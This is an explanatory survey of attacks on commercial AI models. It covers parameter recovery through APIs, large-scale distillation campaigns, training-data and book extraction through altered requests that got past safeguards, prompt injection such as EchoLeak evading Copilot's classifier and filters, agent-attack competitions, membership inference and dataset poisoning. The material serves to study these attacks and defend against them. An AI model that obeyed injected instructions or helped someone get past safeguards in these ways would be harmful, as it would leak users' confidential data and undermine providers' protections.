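Removing logit bias altogether would have been safer. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without it. But customers use it to block words and control the form of an answer. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of forbidden tokens instead, which would serve some of these customers without helping the attacker. A company could also mislead the attacker about the hidden size by adding random dimensions that barely affect the output. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, its hidden size appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

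Finlayson and colleagues did not think the companies needed to change anything. An outsider who can measure the space in which a model's scores lie can also check for unannounced changes to the model. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the last layer has changed. The new restrictions made both the attack and this kind of audit harder. Because the attack recovers little that a competitor could use, customers may have lost more from the restrictions than the companies gained.

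### What restricted APIs still reveal

More recent work has recovered little more of the model, even when researchers assumed generous access. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the possible vectors form a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who could fit that ellipse would reduce the unknown transformation G to a rotation or reflection. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted the ellipse for a model with 1 million parameters and h = 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of h, so h = 4,096 would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times longer. They consider the method infeasible for production models.

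An API that gives the order of the tokens without their probabilities can still expose a model's parameters. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) approximately recovered the last layer of open models from full rankings. This works because a model with a small hidden size can produce only a tiny share of all possible rankings. With seven tokens and a hidden size of 3, for example, a random matrix could produce 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. A company can prevent the attack by publishing only the top of each ranking, if it cuts the list short enough.

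*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NightVision, the most ambitious attempt on a restricted API. It needs only the log-probability of the token the model produces, and no logit bias. The attacker sends strange prompts that mix scripts, emoji and Braille, which make the next token hard to predict, so the model produces a wide variety of tokens. The attacker repeats each prompt up to a million times and keeps the tokens that appeared for every retained prompt. The log-probabilities of those tokens form a complete matrix, and its singular values indicate h as before.

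NightVision then uses response times to estimate the number of layers, L. For long prompts, the time before the first token appears grows roughly in proportion to

L · ℓ² · h,

where ℓ is the length of the prompt. The attacker measures the constant of proportionality on open models, times the target on prompts of several lengths, and solves for L. The total number of parameters follows approximately from L and h.

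On 32 open models, the estimate of the hidden size was off by an average of 23%. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. If the true size is 4,096, a 23% error gives an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the researchers supplied the correct hidden size. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%.

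The attack is also expensive. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack would need. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of one model's size would cost about $400,000. The full attack sends each of 20,000 prompts a million times, and those 20 billion calls would take about 230 days at 1,000 calls a second. Rate limits or monitoring would probably stop it long before it finished.

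Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision using response times measured on a system they controlled, not on a commercial API, where the hardware may be unknown and the provider may serve many customers at once. Their results show that a single log-probability still carries information about a model's structure, but not that an outsider could extract that information from a product.

They describe one log-probability per token as the least that modern APIs reveal, but some reveal less. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the API's error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates this restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Without log-probabilities, NightVision can't estimate the hidden size, which it needs to estimate depth.

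An attacker who receives only text can still roughly estimate a model's size. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Li that asks the model obscure factual questions it can answer only from memory. A model needs more parameters to store more facts, so the attacker can estimate the parameter count by comparing the model's share of correct answers with those of open models of known size. A company can't easily hide this information, because customers want the model to answer factual questions.

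## Copying a model's abilities through mass querying

An attacker who receives only text can't calculate a model's parameters, but can train another model to write similar text, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Using it on another company's model without permission is model extraction. US companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a scale far beyond any laboratory experiment.

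### From prompts to a trained model

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. The attacker first chooses prompts. To copy a broad ability such as programming, they need many varied tasks, which a company with its own chatbot can take from its users' conversations.

The attacker then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if they can get it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out. For example, if the teacher is asked to fix a bug, its answer may be one changed line, while its reasoning shows which causes it considered and why it rejected most of them.

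The attacker then discards refusals and wrong answers, for example by running any code to see whether it works, and puts the rest into a uniform format.

Finally, the attacker trains the student to predict each stored answer one token at a time. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. This requires no log-probabilities from the teacher, so the API restrictions that hinder parameter recovery don't prevent it.

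The attacker can also use the teacher to score answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and the attacker trains the student to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The student then learns from the scores without copying the teacher's wording.

### Copying small models with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested how little an attacker needs to know to copy a model. BERT is a public language model that companies adapted to particular tasks by training it further on their own data. The researchers adapted it to four tasks, then attacked the resulting models, starting again from BERT but without any of the task data.

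One version of the attack used random strings of words from Wikipedia's vocabulary as queries, and another used real Wikipedia text. For tasks that needed a question, the researchers made one by picking random words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" in front, and adding a question mark. The costs below are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Original's score | Copy's score, random words | Copy's score, Wikipedia text | Agreement with original, Wikipedia text |
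|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer yes or no | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Answer yes or no, 50 times the data | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 84.7% |

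The third row gives a score out of 100 for how well two answers overlap, and the other rows give the share of correct or matching labels. The $5 copy is worse than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time. Hiding the original model's confidence scores would not have helped its owner much, since the copies built from Wikipedia text lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the attacker saw only labels.

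The copies were accurate but did not reliably match the original's outputs. The question-answering copy built from Wikipedia text agreed with the original fairly well on real questions, but its agreement score fell to 59.2 on new artificial queries like those it had trained on. The copy built from random words scored 50.5 on new queries like its own training data, so such a copy would be a poor guide to the original's mistakes.

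Most of the copies' ability came from BERT. When Krishna and colleagues trained a small network without BERT on the Wikipedia queries, it scored only 58.9 at question answering. The same network scored 79.5 when trained on the original model's answers to real questions. A copy that started from XLNet, a stronger public model, scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for one that started from BERT. A developer that already has a good model can therefore learn more from the same stolen answers.

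### Whether copying saves money

Zhu, Hu and colleagues argue in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) that the cost-effectiveness of extraction "has been exaggerated". Building on work by Shafran and colleagues, they point out that an attacker still has to collect suitable inputs. The API only labels those inputs, and using it may not be much cheaper than labelling them in the usual way.

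An attacker without suitable inputs can generate artificial ones, but this is very inefficient. One well-known attack of this kind sent 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.97% accuracy and produced a copy with only 40.61% accuracy. Those queries would have cost $48,000 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

Zhu and colleagues then presented a much cheaper attack. They chose public photographs whose class names resembled the target's. After 100,000 queries, or $240 at the same price, their copy was right 94.37% of the time.

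They also made each answer more useful for training the student model. Suppose a classifier assigns a picture probabilities of 99% dog, 0.9% wolf and 0.1% car. A student trained on these numbers learns little except "dog". The attacker can raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With τ = 10 they become 47%, 29% and 24%, so the student also learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than a car.

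These experiments used small image classifiers that the researchers controlled, and the argument about labelling costs probably doesn't carry over to large language models. A person can label a photograph in a second or two, but an expert might need hours to write a solution to a hard programming problem. When the teacher is a language model, its answers replace that expert work.

### The accusations

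Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell it.

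OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In a White House memo in April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

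Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of the companies. It also mentions that Google published its own report on the problem earlier that year.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
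| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different periods, and better detection may explain part of the increase. The counts also don't measure training data directly. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least a portion for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

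Of the other two companies, MiniMax allegedly set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect users' exchanges. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which would not require it to query the model itself.

Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, says the campaigns began by late 2024, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. Anthropic's report mentions all of these companies except StepFun.

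### Useful abilities instead of an exact copy

If the accusations are accurate, these companies, unlike most researchers who study extraction, mainly wanted to copy the abilities most useful to them, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. To reproduce the old model exactly, it would have had to keep querying that model.

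DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers and reply to politically sensitive questions in ways that Chinese censors would accept. The second task suggests that DeepSeek wanted its own model to behave differently from Claude. According to the advisory, most of the companies learned from several American models at once, which would also keep their own models from matching any one of them.

The budgets also differed. Krishna and colleagues estimated that they spent at most about $516 per attack. If each exchange with Claude cost 3 cents, an invented figure, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million, which is a lot for a researcher but little for a company that trains large models. The real cost could have been higher, because long programming tasks use many tokens. It could also have been lower, because the resellers, according to Anthropic, often paid with stolen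 cards or used other customers' stolen credentials.

### Why limits on single accounts miss the traffic

The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). If the accounts were active for a month, that would be around 22 prompts a day each, which would look normal for somebody using Claude at work. The September report gives enough detail to calculate daily rates for three campaigns.

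| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would not have affected the average account in the first two campaigns. It might have caught a few very busy accounts that the average hides, but an attacker can avoid this by spreading the work more evenly. The limit would have cut Alibaba's peak traffic sharply, unless Alibaba had found 30,000 accounts to spread it over. That is possible, since Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The limit would also stop many honest programmers, because a coding assistant can send a separate request for every step it takes.

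Examining the prompts from a single account doesn't help much either. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business customer might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability. The provider therefore has to compare accounts, as Blacklight does for pictures. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share a payment method or send synchronized requests. Resellers make this harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

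Krishna and colleagues tested a detector for unnatural queries that recognised their random strings at least 98.8% of the time on two tasks. They warned that it would work only if attackers could not easily collect real queries. The accused companies can collect them easily because their chatbots have many users. Anthropic says that Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude, so such a detector would have had no unnatural queries to detect.

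### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the traffic existed is fairly good. Anthropic has the logs and payment records, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Its attribution of the traffic to particular companies is harder to assess, because outsiders can't check any of the evidence for it. Anthropic says that internet addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Resellers complicate attribution further, because Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

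The accusers are also competitors of the accused, or agencies of a rival government. In its February post, Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but if they relied on the companies' data, their advisory is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's two accounts include no replies from the accused companies, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October.

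The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list. It later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant those versions.

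The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, among the models that Moonshot used. It also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's September report mentions Fable as a target only in connection with Zhipu. Moonshot could have bought that data from a reseller, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict. These problems cast little doubt on whether the campaigns happened, but they make the advisory a weak source on which data went into which model.

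The most disputed claim is that distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, and Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Neither gives an estimate that an outsider could verify. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator, Qian, who says such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

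The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much a model gained from them. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion, a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. But carefully chosen examples can have a large effect late in training, as the BERT experiments showed. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

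A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's data and one without, and compare their abilities. OpenAI used a similar design in an internal study of cyber skills. Each student started from the same pretrained model, and OpenAI examined how much more a student learned when it had the teacher's exact reasoning as well as the text users normally see. Such a study can show how much distillation helps a student OpenAI chose, but not how much it helped DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had strong models and engineers of their own.

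Watermarking could let outsiders check whether one model was trained on another's answers. Krishna and colleagues had their API answer 0.1% of queries wrongly and keep a record of them. On the sentence-comparison task, a copy trained on data that included the wrong answers repeated 52.8% of them, and 87.2% after longer training, while a copy trained without them gave the same wrong answers 2.8% of the time. Anyone can download and query an open model such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so a provider could publish its record and let others run the test. The method fails if the suspected model learned only from the original model's scores, and an attacker who expects a watermark can try to remove it.

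Copying a model's abilities might not legally be theft, even if the copying is proved. LawAI, a research institute, thinks a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It also argues that breaking a provider's terms of service can't by itself count as theft, but that using false identities to get access raises a more serious legal question.

### What the providers changed

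Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers. The penalties include bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

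The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. As an invented example, suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of reasoning a month, of which Anthropic could see 80. If the new safeguards cut the visible 80 to 4 but left the hidden 20 unchanged, Anthropic would measure a fall of 95%, while the true fall would be 76%. The estimate also covers only reasoning, and distillers can still train on Claude's final answers, though these are less valuable to them.

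OpenAI reports a larger improvement from a controlled test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This is also an internal result. An average of 0.2% could mean that every technique works once in 500 attempts, or that one technique in 500 works every time.

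The second case would be much worse for OpenAI. Anthropic says one company tried over 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked reliably, the attacker would have 24 to choose from until the provider blocked them.

Blocking an attacker at one provider may also send them to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A fall in attacks on one model can therefore overstate how much harder distillation has become across the industry.

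Defenses against this copying also burden honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts its system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a large service, even that rate could mean many wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic may also require users it suspects to prove their identity, and ban those who don't.

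Some restrictions also affect developers who are not suspected of copying. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so all users see less of it. According to an Anthropic help page, new API accounts using several recent models can no longer change the messages, tools or instructions around a piece of Claude's reasoning during a conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses, which presumably include shortening a long conversation to save money, and suggests other ways to achieve them.

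The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. Customers who are wrongly suspected may never find out that they are getting worse answers, whereas they would notice being blocked and could complain.

The provider also loses money when it blocks distillers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, so at least some of the distillers had been paying. A smaller company that sells access to a specialised model might find it harder to refuse that income, and would have fewer accounts to compare when looking for a coordinated campaign.

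## Attacks on language-model products

A company that distils a language model copies its abilities. Other attackers want to extract the model's training text or make the product act against its users.

These attacks should reach products more directly than attacks on images do. A patch on a stop sign has to work after it has been printed, exposed to the weather and captured by a camera, and an altered photograph has to look ordinary. A language-model product accepts text as its normal input, so the attacker's words arrive as written. They don't have to look harmless if only the model reads them, and anyone with an account can test different wordings directly on the product instead of on a surrogate model. But the provider runs every copy of the product and can change the model or its filters for all customers at once.

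### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text, especially text that appears many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first measured this on open models whose training data they could search. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and looked for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. Such passages made up between 0.2% and 1.4% of the output.

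The same approach nearly failed on ChatGPT, where copied passages made up only 0.02% of 50 million tokens. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, so it usually replied to the snippets instead of continuing them. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without this conversational training, the figure was 0.85%. The researchers then found that a certain repetitive request made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and output some of its training text word for word.

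Queries worth $200 produced over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest with more than 4,000 characters. Of the outputs tested for personal information, 16.9% contained real details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, belonging to dozens of people. The attacker couldn't choose whose details came out, so the method is a poor way to investigate a particular person.

Since OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers had to confirm the passages by searching 9 terabytes of public web text. The search missed about half of them. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in the 9 terabytes.

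An ordinary privacy test would have missed the text that ChatGPT had memorised. In such a test, Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages it had revealed, each without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%. The conversational training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

The attack did not work on any other production model the researchers tried. They found it in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August, and waited 90 days before publishing. The result is strong evidence that a product can leak its training data, but it provides little information about how many products do.

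### Books from four products

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Earlier work had recovered nearly complete books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to do the same with four commercial models. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. The researchers sent the other two models randomly altered versions of the request until a version got past the safeguards.

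They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order, to exclude chance resemblances. The share extracted is m / |B|, where m is the number of words in these passages and |B| is the length of the book. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost |
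|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Harry Potter was an unusually easy case. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorised them, and in most experiments they still recovered no more than 10% of the book. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. None of the four models could continue the control, a novel published in July 2025, after they had all been trained.

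Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the companies, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the best single run. The figure for GPT-4.1 is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests later.

They notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though it may simply have been retiring an old model. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the products.

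People can pirate a novel for less than the $120 it cost to extract one from a model. The risk falls mainly on the providers, because courts are considering whether a model that can reproduce a book contains an illegal copy of it. In two American cases, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial extraction of their works. A German court has ruled that memorised text can infringe copyright, and OpenAI is appealing.

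### Prompt injection and permissions

In a database, a programmer can mark a customer's entry as data so that the software never runs it as a command. A prompt that mixes instructions with outside text has no equally reliable safeguard against injection. Developers can put labels around an outside document, but the model's handling of those labels depends on its training, and it may not always treat the document as data.

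How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on the product's permissions. If an assistant can read only the web page it is summarizing, the worst result is probably a misleading summary. If it can also read private files and send data out, an injected instruction can make it send those files to an attacker.

Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that lets an attacker steal confidential information by email (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attacker needs no account in the victim's organisation and only sends an employee an email. The attack exploits Copilot's permission to read both the employee's email and every file the employee can open. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in the email. It then puts confidential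 details into its answer in a form that makes the employee's software send them to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences at several of these stages. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule limited which websites an answer could load content from. Aim Security found a way around each. It got past the classifier by wording the email as an ordinary request to a colleague.

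Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attack still works only if the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the email, and no one has published a figure for how often that would happen. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Like the hidden instructions that Trail of Bits put into shrunken pictures, EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product and has no known victims.

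Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external email separate from an organisation's internal documents. This would have blocked the attack whatever the email said, but it makes the assistant less useful, because an employee may well want Copilot to compare a customer's complaint with the company's own records.

### A public competition

EchoLeak required skilled researchers and several separate flaws. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The participants competed for $171,800 in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. They tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing another patient's medical records.

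The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session, in which a participant could presumably make several attempts, was 12.7%. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while requests typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%, so an agent that refuses such requests from its user may still follow instructions hidden in a document.

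Successful attacks often worked on other models too, especially if they had first worked on one of the more robust ones. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all of them. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these rates overstate a beginner's chances and are a better guide to those of someone with a collection of proven attacks. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

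The tools in the competition were simulated, and participants got quick feedback on every attempt. A real company might notice thousands of strange requests, close an attacker's account, or require a person to approve purchases. The competition therefore tested the agents' models and instructions without most of the protection a product can add. The models also date from early 2025.

### Injections on the open web

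*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined whether people outside research use prompt injection by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 typical phrases. Removing articles about prompt injection and other false matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Searches of two other indexes brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the apparent purposes of these injections, some of which had more than one.

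| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stopping AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of the people who placed the injections were defending their own websites. In the crawl, the sites' own operators placed about 81% of the injections. Across all the sources, about 70% of injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

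Prompt injections rarely worked in 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues, in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading from a hidden comment.

At these rates, random browsing is not very dangerous. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every four months. If it obeyed 8% of them, it would follow one roughly every four years, and the most likely result would be nonsensical output. But an attacker can also email an injection to a chosen victim, and a crawl of public pages doesn't measure how common such emails are.

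A search for typical phrases also finds mainly crude injections. The EchoLeak email was written to avoid sounding like an injection, so the search would probably have missed similar text on a web page. Google's scan of a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month had the same limitation. Google found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were less sophisticated than attacks researchers had already published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

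Some attackers stand to gain from injections. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, the research team of a security company, reports finding web pages with injections meant to get advertisements past an AI reviewer, the first case of this kind it had seen. This is evidence of a real attempt, which EchoLeak and the competition do not provide. The two large scans counted injections on web pages but did not measure how many people lost money or data because of them.

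Providers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't "solve" it and move on. A company that uses an AI agent should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can read and do without approval.

### Membership inference on large models

Membership inference is much harder on large language models than on the small models where it first worked well. In the simple version of the attack, the attacker treats an unusually low error on a record as a sign that the model was trained on it. A small classifier may be trained on the same few thousand records dozens of times, so its error on them falls a long way. A large language model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others, so each one changes the model very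 little.

In an invented example, training on a document lowers a language model's error on it from 3.00 to 2.95, while errors on different documents range from 2 to 4 depending on how predictable they are. An error of 2.5 would then reflect the document's predictability more than whether the model was trained on it. Membership in the training data is also less clear for text, because a news article may be missing from the data while other articles in the data quote it at length.

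Researchers often score membership inference attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, and attributed this to the large training sets, the small number of passes through them, and the unclear boundary between text in the training data and text outside it.

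Those attacks avoided the expensive step that makes the strongest ones work, which left open whether a better-equipped attacker would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without it. If ℓ is the target model's error on the record, the attacker then computes

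Λ = p(ℓ | record included) / p(ℓ | record left out),

estimating both probabilities from the reference models. This corrects for how predictable the record is. If the error is usually about 2.4 without the record and 2.3 with it, a target error of 2.3 suggests membership, even though many other documents have lower errors.

Hayes and colleagues trained reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. At 0.7, if the attack compared a record from the training data with one from outside it, it would choose the wrong one as the training record three times in ten. Its result would therefore be poor evidence that a company used a particular document.

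This attack works in the laboratory, but an outsider would do worse against a commercial model. They would have to train many models of similar size on similar data, so the product's scale protects it. They would also need the target model's error on the record being tested, which they can't calculate if the API returns no log-probabilities.

The protection against membership inference is weaker for unusual records, because an attack with a low average success rate can still work on the few records that the model has memorised. Anyone who gets a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage has good evidence that the passage was in its training data, without needing a reference model. Protection is also weaker when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of private records and goes through them many times, because these conditions are closer to those in which membership inference first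 succeeded.

### Poisoning data from the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows that it can be easy for an attacker to gain control of a small part of even a very large training set collected from the web. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains in those addresses have since expired. An attacker can buy one and put a different picture at the old address, and developers who download the collection later will get the new picture with the old caption.

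In 2022, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of about 400 million, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. A search for signs that someone was already doing this found none. A collection's publisher can prevent the attack by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that developers can reject any that have changed. This would also reject pictures that a website had only resized.

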